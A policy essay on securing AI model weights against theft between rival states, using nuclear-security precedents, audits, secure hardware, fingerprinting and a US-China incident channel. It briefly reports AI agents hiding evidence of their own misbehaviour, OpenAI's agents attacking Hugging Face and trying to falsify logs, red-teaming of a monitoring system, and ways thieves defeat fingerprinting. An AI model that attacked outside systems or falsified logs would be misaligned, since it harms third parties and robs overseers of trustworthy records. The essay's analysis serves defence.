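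METR, which evaluates frontier models, already does something similar for other risks. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version of a risk report, gave it a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR marks the conclusions that rest on evidence outsiders cannot see. More recently, METR reports that one of its employees and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models and found several new weaknesses. Neither exercise tested whether a thief could copy the weights.

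Three newer measures could bring auditors closer to the weights. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting third-party evaluators who would work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Later that month, six American companies signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An Illinois law requires audits from 2028. The table compares these measures with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. Its entries for the pledges, the accord and the law are largely inferences from their purposes.

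| Arrangement | What compels it | Security evidence an auditor would see | Who would receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Nothing yet | Internal records, systems and staff interviews, with more access at higher levels | The board in full, some regulators, and the public in redacted form |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies' own promises | Whatever the company opens to them, ideally access logs and incident reports as they happen | The company, and the public where the company agrees |
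| White House accord | Nothing, since it is voluntary and unenforceable | The company's internal controls, which may include those on weights | Probably the board committee that the accord also calls for |
| Illinois law | State law, from 2028 | Records showing whether the developer follows its safety rules, including any on weights | The company, and state officials or the public to the extent that the law provides |

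None of these arrangements is designed to inform a foreign government. Beijing would see only what the public sees, from an auditor that an American company had probably chosen and paid. Washington would have no more reason to trust the outside assessments that China's cybersecurity rules require for important computer systems.

Auditors also lack an agreed method for checking whether a company meets the field's several security standards, according to *AI Security Priorities*. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such checks. It suggests learning from American nuclear regulation, under which at least two government inspectors work full time at every reactor site. Embedded evaluators would be similar, except that they would be on site at the company's invitation rather than by law.

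The shortage of methods matters less for joint protection against criminals. According to the same paper, companies can already hire teams that can imitate OC3 attackers, often at a high price, but no commercial team can fully imitate the strongest states.

### A box that answers questions

Hardware might give a rival evidence of protection that doesn't depend on an auditor's word. A secure weight module is a proposed device that would hold a model's weights and do all the calculations with them inside a tamper-resistant case. It would accept questions and return answers, but have no command for copying the weights. Banks keep their encryption keys in similar devices, but those do simple arithmetic on short numbers, while a weight module would need roughly the computing power of an AI chip.

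Nobody has built the complete module, and it is probably several years from production. *AI Security Priorities* divides the work into parts, including a chip that can only run a model, a case that resists attack by a state's laboratory, and an interface that limits how much each answer reveals. Leading firms have estimated that the case alone would take between 18 months and four years. The paper's goal is for the module to reduce speed by less than 10%.

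A module could prove something to a rival in three steps:

1. The rival sends the module a random number, so that the owner cannot reply with an old recording.
2. The module returns a signed message containing that number, the version of its built-in program and a fingerprint of the weights. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes it, and nobody can work back from it to the weights.
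3. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and the fingerprint against the list of models that the agreement covers.

If all three match, the rival knows that a genuine module holds the listed model and runs the approved program, and it has learned almost nothing about the model or the building. But it does not know whether the company keeps another copy on an ordinary server. The company probably does, because the proposed chip cannot train a model. Someone could still copy the model's abilities through distillation, since the module has to give useful answers.

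The rival also has to trust whoever made the module, which brings back China's worry about American chips. *AI Security Priorities* treats who creates and holds the keys as a policy question as well as an engineering one. To address the trust problem, the owner could buy more modules than it needs and let the rival pick a few to take apart, an approach borrowed from ideas for checking warheads.

### An invented review between two hostile states

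Suppose two hostile countries, A and B, have agreed to protect certain models against an OC3 group with help from an insider. Each has 20 sites that hold the weights, and each agrees to have three of them reviewed every year. The review's leader and testers come from third countries that both accept, as the Moroccan leader did in Pakistan. One observer comes from the other side.

Before the review, A gives the leader a sealed, numbered list of its 20 sites. B draws three numbers, and A learns which sites were chosen two days before the team arrives. At each site the company has stored a decoy, a one-terabyte file of random numbers, under the same protection as the real weights. The testers try to steal the decoy with the same budget as the agreed attacker and the help of one employee who acts as an insider. B's observer watches the testers set the rules and sees whether the theft succeeds,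 but stays out of the server rooms.

| Subject | Shown to the testers | Summarised for B | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft test | The site's defences, as they meet them | Pass or fail, the date and the methods allowed | The route in, which only A's repair team receives |
| Limit on outgoing data | How much of the decoy got out | Whether a full copy would take more than 20 days | The limit itself |
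| Copies of the weights | Storage records and fingerprints at the three sites | The total number of sites and copies | The other 17 locations, and military copies |
| Staff checks | Proof that everyone with access has a current check | The share of staff who have one | Names, and the warning signs that A looks for |

The random draw matters more than anything in the table. If four of A's 20 sites are weak and A chooses which three to open, A can keep B from ever seeing a weak one. If B draws the three at random, the chance of missing all four weak sites is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18, or about 49%, so B has a 51% chance of reaching at least one. A second draw the next year raises that chance to about 76% over the two reviews. These figures assume that the testers recognise a weak site when they visit it.

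The results of a mock attack might be misleading if the site knew what was coming. In 2003, guards at Y-12 did so much better than computer models had predicted, which was that they would lose at least two of the four scenarios, that the result was investigated. The Energy Department's inspector general reported in January 2004 that some of the guards had seen the plans beforehand. Country B should therefore compare results with predictions and ask for a repeat when a site does much better than its equipment suggests. Two days' notice leaves less time for rehearsal than the two years Pakistan had, though a determined host could still cheat.

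A could also leave its worst site off the list. If B's satellites or spies found a large data centre that looked suspicious, B could ask the leader whether it was listed. The leader would answer yes or no without naming any other site, and B would not have to explain how it had found the site. An employee might also report the omission if A's law protected people who spoke to the leader.

Records are another weak point, because a host can edit them and its software might too. METR warned in October 2026 that AI agents had begun to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should guard their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical systems. The testers could compare the site's logs with the network operator's count of outgoing data, which the site does not control.

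The clearest proof of a false assurance would be a stolen model on sale. If the thief had not altered the file, its fingerprint would match the list, and the leader could reopen the last review to see whether the site had passed. A could still say that the defences were sound on the day of the review and failed later, and the lapse dates on each finding would only partly settle that dispute. If the thief kept the copy and used it quietly, the other side might never have a reason to question the assurance.

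## Responding to theft

Any defence can fail, so an arrangement between rivals also has to cover the response to a theft. States wrote such rules for nuclear material in 1979 and extended them in 2005. The rules rely on stolen uranium having a physical location, where police might find it and return it.

### Crime, notice and return

The amended Convention, as printed in the Canada Treaty Series, requires the parties to tell one another in advance whom to contact. A state that suffers a theft, or learns of a credible threat of one, must take steps to inform "as soon as possible" the other states it believes are concerned and, where appropriate, the IAEA. If a state asks for help, the others must give as much as is feasible under their own laws. They must also return any stolen material they recover.

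The robbed state decides for itself which other states are concerned, and Article 6 excuses it from sharing anything that its own law keeps secret or that would endanger its security. So an embarrassed government could probably stay quiet for some time without clearly breaking the treaty.

Article 7 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material lists the crimes that every party must punish. Stealing nuclear material is a crime whatever the thief's purpose, as is moving it across a border without authority, attempting either act, or organising others to commit one. Receiving or possessing the material is a crime only if this causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial damage. Article 11A stops a state from refusing extradition solely because the crime was political. The original 1979 text requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite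 him or pass the case to its own prosecutors, who may still decide that the evidence is too weak.

A second treaty, the International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, deals with what thieves might do with stolen material. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2005, working from a Russian draft. It has been in force since 2007, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined. The treaty makes it a crime to possess radioactive material or a nuclear device with intent to kill or seriously injure people or do substantial damage. Unlike the amended Convention, it also covers stolen military material. A state that seizes such material must make it safe, hold it under IAEA safeguards and return it to the state it belongs to.

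The Convention's crime of theft is the better model for weights, because nobody will know on the day of the theft what the thief intends. The harm test for possession may also be worth copying, because thousands of curious people may download a stolen model if someone publishes it, and no government could prosecute them all. An employee might leak a model because he believes everyone should have it, so the rule on political crimes could matter more for weights than it has for uranium.

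### Uranium in a car boot

On 29 May 1999 Bulgarian customs officers at Ruse, on the Danube border with Romania, searched the car of a nervous Turkish driver. They found a lead container hidden in the boot and a document that mentioned uranium-235. The container held a glass ampoule, packed in yellow wax, with a few grams of black powder inside. The driver said that he had bought it in Moldova and had failed to sell it in Turkey.

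Scientists in Sofia identified the powder as HEU, and Bulgaria later gave it to the United States, where researchers at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, spent months studying it. This work, called nuclear forensics, uses the composition, age and packaging of seized material to narrow down where it came from.

The uranium was about 72% uranium-235. It also contained about 12% uranium-236, which is almost absent in nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. The material had therefore been inside a reactor, and the researchers calculated that it was originally enriched to about 90%. A chemical plant later separated it from the used fuel.

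They could also date that separation. Uranium-234 decays very slowly into thorium-230, and purification removes the thorium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago it happened. After six years there are about 17 atoms of thorium-230 for every million atoms of uranium-234. The measurements dated the last purification to 1993. The lead, the paper and the wax suggested that somebody had packed the sample in eastern Europe.

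None of this identified the plant. Laboratories can match a sample to a source only if they have records or samples from that source, and governments keep most of these to themselves. Other seizures helped more. French police found half a gram in similar packaging in Paris in 2001, and the Moldovan seizure of 2011 produced another sample. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, reported that forensic work had tied all three samples to the same stock, and that American officials suspected Mayak, a Russian plant in the Urals. Russia has not publicly confirmed this. It is still unknown who took the uranium, when it left the plant and how much more there is.

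### Copies that nobody can take back

The Bulgarian officers at least removed a few grams from the market, whereas RAND counted the Meta and Mistral leaks as cases where weights had escaped for good. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies continued to circulate. When a Mistral model appeared online in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that a customer's employee had leaked it. He did not demand its removal, and suggested that the person who had posted it might credit Mistral.

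Police can wipe a disk recovered from a thief, but nobody can prove that the thief made no other copies. PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, paid hackers after a break-in in December 2024 and watched a video that supposedly showed them deleting the data. By May 2025, someone was using the same data to extort money from school districts.

A thief can copy a model in hours, so searching for the original copy soon becomes pointless. The governments can still warn people who might be attacked, prosecute the thieves, recognise the model when it reappears and make it harder to run.

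### Recognising a stolen model

The simplest way to identify stolen weights is to compare their file fingerprint with the one a secure module would report, but a thief can defeat this check by changing one weight. Investigators need tests that still work after the thief trains the model further or compresses it.

Investigators who have the suspect file can compare its weights directly with the original's. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately differ throughout, while a modified copy stays recognisably close to its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 published models. The test correctly identified every related pair, and it still worked when one model had been trained much further.

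Investigators will more often be able to question a suspected stolen model than to inspect its weights. To identify stolen copies this way, a developer can train the model to give particular answers to secret questions. Each question may work only once, because whoever runs the stolen copy can then block it, so a developer needs many of them. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 such questions and answers in one of Meta's eight-billion-parameter models without noticeably harming its other abilities.

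Not all the fingerprints need to survive. Suppose an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving any one secret answer, and investigators ask 20 questions. The probability that it gives five or more of the secret answers is about one in 700,000, so a copy that has lost three quarters of its fingerprints would still stand out.

A determined thief has ways to evade fingerprinting besides training the model further. Later in 2025, Nasery and other researchers attacked ten fingerprinting methods as a dishonest host might, and got past all ten while keeping the model useful. Some methods used secret questions so odd that the host could filter them out. Others needed an exact answer, so a small change in its wording defeated them.

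*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi et al., 2025) describes a newer method that doesn't require planting anything in the model. Models tend to remember text better if it appeared later in training, and the developer knows the order of the training text, which a thief normally does not. If the suspect model's memory follows that order, it almost certainly comes from the developer's model. In tests on more than 40 modified copies of small models, the probability of so close a match by chance was about one in 100 million or less in all but six cases. The largest model tested had 12 billion parameters. The method works best when the suspect service reveals the probabilities its model assigns to text.

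A copied model can sometimes be recognised without special tools, as a cross-border case in 2024 showed. Students at Stanford published a model that they presented as their own. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had trained their model to read ancient writing on bamboo strips from an unpublished collection, and the Stanford model could read the strips too, with similar mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew it. The Chinese model was already free to download, so this was plagiarism rather than theft of secret weights, but the same evidence would have been equally useful for identifying a stolen model.

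All these tests identify the model, a stronger result than Livermore had for the Bulgarian uranium, but they do not show where the thief got the copy. A developer could plant different secret questions in the copy at each site. Mistral seems to have done this with customers, since Mensch described the leaked version as watermarked. But a thief who steals from two sites could compare the files and look for the differences.

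### Warnings, servers and courts

The content of a warning depends on what the stolen model can do. If the model is good at hacking, its developer can use its own copy to find software flaws before the thief does and report them to the software's makers. If the model can help to make pathogens, the warning should go to public health agencies and to companies that synthesise DNA to order, which can then screen orders more strictly. Neither warning requires the developer to explain how the theft happened.

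Hosting companies can delete a published copy of stolen weights and close the accounts of people who run it, but they cannot stop a group from sharing it privately. Denying hardware is harder, because the American licensing rule for overseas data centres covers only large amounts of computing power and would not apply to a gang that needs one server. Protected chips, which keep a cloud company from seeing a developer's weights, would also keep it from detecting a stolen model.

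Prosecution has the weakest legal basis. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens. In October 2025 China and dozens of other states signed a UN convention on cybercrime. If a state refused to extradite its own citizen, the convention would require it to consider prosecuting him itself. The United States did not sign at that ceremony. The two governments could adopt the nuclear rule directly, with each promising to put its own citizens on trial if they steal weights. Police cooperation may be possible, since Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that joint work against online fraud had produced results, according to Global Times.

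### The incident channel

The only relevant arrangement between the United States and China is the channel for AI incidents they announced in September 2026. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Americans kept chip export controls out of it. Sedensky reported that the proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. Trump and Xi agreed to the channel days later. On 10 November Bessent described it as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times reported.

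Little else is public. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the term covers a stolen model and who sits at each end of the channel. No public account of the Shenzhen meeting seems to answer either question.

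The uses that experts expect would mostly leave theft out. Those whom VOA interviewed described these triggers:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that a likely one would be an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.
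- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

A gang that copies a model may not have used AI to do it, and has not yet hurt anyone except the AI company. Under Chan's test, Beijing would therefore hear about a stolen American model only after somebody had used it, when a warning would have lost much of its value.

There are arguments for a narrow definition. Officials who receive many alerts stop reading them carefully, and governments that use a channel to report thefts will also use it to accuse each other of spying. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so Washington may resist anything that looks like a duty to report. But the two governments could add theft in one sentence that covers only models on an agreed list and thieves who do not appear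 to work for a state. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic rule making its companies report serious incidents. Existing rules differ a good deal. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report major security incidents within four hours, which would probably include a costly theft of weights. The companies that signed the European code of practice promised to report a theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within five days. California's law counts such a theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so an American company could have to report a theft to the EU but not to California.

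### The first week

Suppose that a criminal group copies a listed model from an American laboratory. The invented timeline below starts when the laboratory notices the theft, which may be long after it happened. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had typically been inside the network for 11 days before anyone detected them.

| Time since discovery | What the laboratory probably knows | Whom it tells | What Washington could tell Beijing |
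|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | A large encrypted transfer went to a rented server | The company that runs the server, and the FBI | If the server is in China, a request to freeze it, without naming the model |
| Day 1 | Which model it was, and whether the copy is complete | American cyber and intelligence agencies, and the large cloud companies | A model on the shared list is loose, and which dangerous abilities it has |
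| Week 1 | Perhaps a suspect, or a copy on sale | Other developers, software makers and, if the copy is spreading, the public | A few secret questions for recognising the copy, and a request for evidence or an arrest |

Identifying a thief may take more than a week. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that they were probably responsible, even though they were its own software. VOA noted that the agents had also tried to falsify logs, so the first evidence a laboratory finds may be wrong.

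The laboratory may keep a theft quiet because it fears lawsuits and the loss of customers, or because the police don't want to alert the thief. Washington has a stronger reason to keep quiet, because telling Beijing about the stolen copy would also alert Chinese intelligence to look for it, and a request to freeze a server would reveal where it is. Russia had no use for a few kilograms of stolen American uranium, but China could learn a lot from a leading American model. Washington would have to judge whether it was worse for a gang to keep the model or for Beijing to get it. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Washington should probably send the request anyway.

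American officials might also suspect that Chinese spies were the thieves, which would make it hard to report the theft to the Chinese government. Trump told Fox News on 19 November that "We spy on China, they spy on us", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*. Asked whether he would request that China stop, he said China would ask the same of him and he didn't know if he would agree.

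Beijing would have a different problem after a theft from a Chinese laboratory. If the thief took the weights from a rented server in Malaysia, reporting the theft would show Washington where a Chinese company was using American chips, while American officials are trying to cut off that access. The company might also fear punishment at home because its weights had left the country without a licence.

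Keeping a theft secret is also risky. If somebody later uses a stolen American model to attack a Chinese power grid, investigators in Beijing may recognise the model and blame the United States. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche raised a similar worry about AI agents that stray into the other country's infrastructure, because it is unclear how either government would show that the attack was not deliberate. A dated notice of the theft, sent before the attack, would be fairly good evidence of innocence.

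The two governments could make that notice easier to send by agreeing on its wording in advance. It would contain the category of the model, the date of discovery and a contact, and each side would promise not to treat it as an admission of poor security or use it to enforce chip controls. Triolo thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Officials could practise with invented thefts before they have a real one to report. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Exchanging test notices every few months would be an easy way to start one.

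## Keeping cooperation going when relations worsen

An incident channel matters most when two governments are quarrelling, which is also when one of them is most likely to stop answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and Beijing declined. Any arrangement to protect weights would face similar disputes. The American nuclear security programme in Russia is the longest test of whether joint security work can survive them, and most of the programme's work did not survive.

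### How American work in Russia ended

The programme that Nunn and Lugar began in 1991 operated under an agreement that shielded American contractors in Russia from taxes and legal liability. Russia accepted those terms when it was poor, but by 2012 it could pay for its own guards. That October it announced that it would not renew the agreement, which lapsed in June 2013. A narrower deal let the US Energy Department keep working at nuclear sites but ended the Pentagon's work with the Russian defence ministry.

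The narrower deal was in use for about eighteen months. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the United States cut back contacts between the two countries' nuclear scientists. That autumn, Russia said it would not help prepare the 2016 summit, complaining that the hosts had more say than other participants and that the subject belonged with the IAEA. In December, Russian officials told their American counterparts that they would stop accepting help at most Russian sites from the new year. Congress restricted money for new projects in Russia at about the same time, so both sides were pulling out.

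American and Russian teams continued one kind of work, shipping Soviet-supplied highly enriched uranium from other countries back to Russia. They removed the last of it from Uzbekistan in 2015 and from Poland in 2016.

Nobody outside Russia can say with much confidence how the break affected security there. The detectors and vault doors the Americans had installed stayed in place, but somebody has to repair the detectors and respond to their alarms. The foreigners who used to see whether this was being done were no longer visiting.

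### The plutonium agreement

The United States and Russia had also agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each of plutonium left over from the Cold War, enough for 8,500 warheads at 4 kg apiece. Under the agreement, signed in 2000 and amended in 2010, both planned to turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. The American fuel plant, in South Carolina, ran far over budget, and in 2016 Washington switched to diluting and burying the plutonium without waiting for the Russian approval that the agreement required.

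Vladimir Putin suspended the agreement that October, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. The Russian law that followed set conditions for resuming it, including an end to American sanctions, compensation for the damage they had done, and fewer American troops in the countries that had joined NATO since 2000. None of these conditions concerned plutonium. Russia was by then using the agreement to press other grievances, though the United States had breached it first.

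The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement stayed suspended for nine years, until Putin signed a law denouncing it on 27 October 2025. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told legislators that none of Russia's conditions for renewal could currently be met, according to TRT World's *Russia dumps plutonium disposition agreement with US*. That article says the amended agreement entered into force in 2011, but IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that it never did, because Russia never officially published the ratification law it signed that year. IPFM also notes that Putin's 2016 decree banned any military use of the plutonium and that the new law does not revoke the ban, which therefore appears to stand. Russia has far more weapons plutonium than it needs, which is probably a better guarantee against military use than the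 decree.

Washington has abandoned its own method too. A presidential order of May 2025 ended the dilution programme, according to IPFM's *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025), and the department offered companies 19.7 tonnes of plutonium. It began negotiations with five of them on 27 May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026). The United States has therefore returned to the idea of turning the plutonium into reactor fuel, roughly as it had agreed with Russia, but no agreement now obliges it to do so.

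### Meetings that went ahead

The parties to the amended Convention opened their first review conference in Vienna on 28 March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. Delegates from 106 of the 129 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China, adopted an outcome document by consensus.

They managed this partly by leaving out the war in Ukraine. The IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022) lists changes since the amendment: growth in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, new kinds of reactor, and shifting threats, "including those related to technological developments in general". It mentions Ukraine only in the list of attendees.

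Much of the negotiating was also done before the invasion. Case Lackner, in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*, describes preparations that started in late 2018, with expert meetings in 2019 and two online sessions of a preparatory committee during the pandemic. The ambassadors of Switzerland and Nigeria then led months of talks on the text. She observes that by the time such a conference opens, governments have usually settled their positions and often the broad outline of the result. The invasion therefore came when the work was nearly finished, and a quarrel at that stage is easier to survive than one at the start.

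The treaty required that first conference. Davenport explains that later ones take place only if a majority of the parties request them, at least five years apart. A majority requested another before the 2022 conference closed, and it is planned for 2027, the earliest year the rule allows. No single government can call it off. Since 2015, the IAEA has also gathered the officials each party names as its point of contact. They meet in Vienna every year to discuss how they apply the treaty, and most are less senior than the conference delegates.

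At the IAEA's larger nuclear security conference in May 2024, ministers could not agree on a joint declaration, although they had adopted one at each earlier conference, in 2013, 2016 and 2020. The co-presidents, from Australia and Kazakhstan, issued their own statement instead, and the experts' sessions went ahead as planned. The 2022 treaty conference probably did better because it had to decide whether an existing text was adequate, and saying yes committed nobody to anything new. By contrast, a ministerial declaration can cover whatever a delegation wants to raise, from disarmament to attacks on reactors.

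The 2027 conference may be harder than the first. Russia still holds the Zaporizhzhia plant, the United States and Israel have bombed Iranian sites, and some parties will want the document to address these actions.

Since 2018 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group, has run an unofficial dialogue on nuclear security with a Chinese arms control association and the state centre that operates the training site outside Beijing. At a July 2026 meeting at the site, both delegations insisted that armed forces should never strike nuclear facilities, according to Thorpe, a fellow at the Initiative. An American diplomat would find that hard to say in public after the strikes on Iran. The experts also agreed that humans should stay involved wherever nuclear sites use AI, and said they wanted to help shape the 2027 conference. Thorpe has reason to think well of a dialogue that his own organisation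 runs, and he concedes that the official channels are down. The experts cannot commit either government to anything, though they can keep the subject under discussion.

### What the survivors had in common

The obvious explanations for why some cooperation lasted are a fixed calendar, good relations between technical staff, low visibility, and funding from both sides. The table also includes the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which American and Russian officials chaired together.

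| Cooperation | Who could call the meetings or the work off | Regular dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American work at Russian sites | Either government | No | Mostly over by 2015 |
| Return of Soviet-supplied fuel from other countries | Either government | No | Continued after 2014 |
| Plutonium agreement | Either government | No | Suspended in 2016, denounced in 2025 |
| Nuclear Security Summits | The host | Every two years | Russia skipped the last one |
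| Global Initiative | Either co-chair | About every two years | Paused in 2022 |
| Treaty conference | Only a majority of the parties | Five years or more apart | Consensus in 2022 |
| IAEA ministerial conference | The IAEA's members | Every three or four years | Met in 2024 without a declaration |
| Unofficial US-China dialogue | The organisers, and in practice Beijing | No | Met in July 2026 |

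Close ties between technical staff do not explain the pattern, because American and Russian laboratory scientists lost their programme despite two decades of shared work and many friendships. Low visibility does not explain it either, since the Global Initiative stopped even though hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it.

Dependence on American money hurt the work inside Russia, because Moscow came to see the help as an insult. Yet Americans paid for much of the fuel shipped back from Uzbekistan and Poland, and Russia kept accepting the fuel. China paid to build the training centre near Beijing, and the United States supplied much of the equipment. The centre is still busy ten years after it opened, so shared funding seems to have kept the institution running, though not the official cooperation that produced it.

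Regular meetings helped only where a third party ran them. The summits and the Global Initiative had regular dates, but the summits depended on the United States, and the Global Initiative depended on the United States and Russia together. The IAEA and its members ran the treaty conference. The shipments from third countries had a different advantage, since neither side had to let the other into its own sites.

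So the cooperation that lasted tended to be the kind that one government could not easily cancel alone, or that required neither side to do anything at home. Eight cases are too few to prove this, and the unofficial dialogue fits the pattern badly, since Beijing could close its own training centre at any time. The pattern is also discouraging, because the work that did the most to protect uranium from theft took place inside Russian buildings and was the most vulnerable to political disputes. A conference that declares a treaty adequate is much more likely to survive a dispute, but it does much less to prevent theft.

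Political disputes can interrupt even cooperation against crime. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing suspended work with the United States on illegal drugs and cross-border crime. It resumed the drugs work after Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in California in November 2023. A fifteen-month gap is a setback for drug police, but it would be more serious for work on stolen weights because several generations of models would come out in that time.

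### One week in November 2026

The AI talks between the United States and China have already been through one difficult week. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company headquartered in China or with its ultimate parent there more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of computing power. An Nvidia H200 rates at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed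 if the data centre later changes whom it serves. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether a Chinese firm owns them indirectly. Shipments of certain chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

The Straits Times reported that Beijing threatened countermeasures and still received Trump warmly. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details about the guardrails or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

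Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). American security services suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, The Straits Times reported. Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had been compromised.

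In 1999 accusations of spying ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. In 2026 both Trump and Bessent said they had not raised the Huang case with the Chinese, which is modest evidence that leaders can keep a scandal out of talks if they want to. The case still caused a dispute in Washington, where Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A sceptical senator would take that to mean the administration went easy on smuggling for the sake of good relations, and would suspect the same of a pact with Beijing on protecting weights.

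American controls had already extended to the models themselves in June 2026, when a suspension cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Such a rule restricts access by nationality, whereas protection against theft limits it to people who need it for their jobs and have passed the checks. A similar rule could exclude Chinese observers from a joint test, since they would also be foreign nationals.

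### Could weight protection stand apart?

Bessent has argued that the understanding with Xi on human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but the same officials run both cooperation and competition with China. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

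The two efforts also overlap in the information they require. Officials running an arrangement on weights would need to know which overseas data centres hold copies and who runs them, and those enforcing the chip rule want nearly the same information. Washington could promise not to pass it on to the enforcers, but Beijing would have no way to check. A neutral office could hold the list instead, as the IAEA holds the treaty's list of contacts, and tell each side only whether the sites on it had passed their reviews.

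The chip rule might advance some of the arrangement's goals. If Chinese companies lose their rented servers in Malaysia, they will store weights at fewer foreign sites. But they may also move to smaller, less careful server providers, which would be worse for security.

Beijing has a reasonable case for linking the two subjects, since it has no reason to cooperate for nothing in return while Washington restricts its companies. An offer of more chips might get an agreement signed, but that agreement would be at risk every time an American official tightened the rules. The plutonium agreement shows how hard it is to revive cooperation once one side has tied it to sanctions and troop deployments. Beijing would be less willing to accept a smaller arrangement without concessions from either side, but such an arrangement would be easier to maintain.

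Such an arrangement should also keep some protections in place if the talks stop. If each country has written SL3 into its own law, its companies still have to meet it after the two governments fall out, much as the vault doors stayed in Russia. The shared exercises and visits by foreign observers would end first, and neither government would then know whether the other was still enforcing its law.

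### Signs to watch for

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the channel without seeing its messages, starting with who answers them. Bessent is the most visible American representative in the AI talks, and he will leave office at some point. A named office in each government, like the Convention's contact points, with staff who stay when ministers change, would be a better sign that the channel will last than another statement by a leader.

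Cooperation can also be judged by whether scheduled talks take place. In September, the White House said the United States and China would hold their next exchange on advanced AI by November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), and the leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen. But leaders meet for many reasons, so their meetings are a poor measure. A meeting of technical officials that went ahead in the same month as a new chip restriction would be much stronger evidence that cooperation can continue when relations worsen. This could be tested soon, as Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, the trade truce comes up for renewal in January, and the Commerce Department is taking comments on the chip rule until 19 January 2027.

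Exercises are harder to fake than meetings because officials responding to a simulated theft have to decide who drafts the notice, who translates it and who will be awake to receive it in the other capital. The two governments could announce the date of an exercise without revealing anything about their defences, and a cancellation during a dispute would then be public too.

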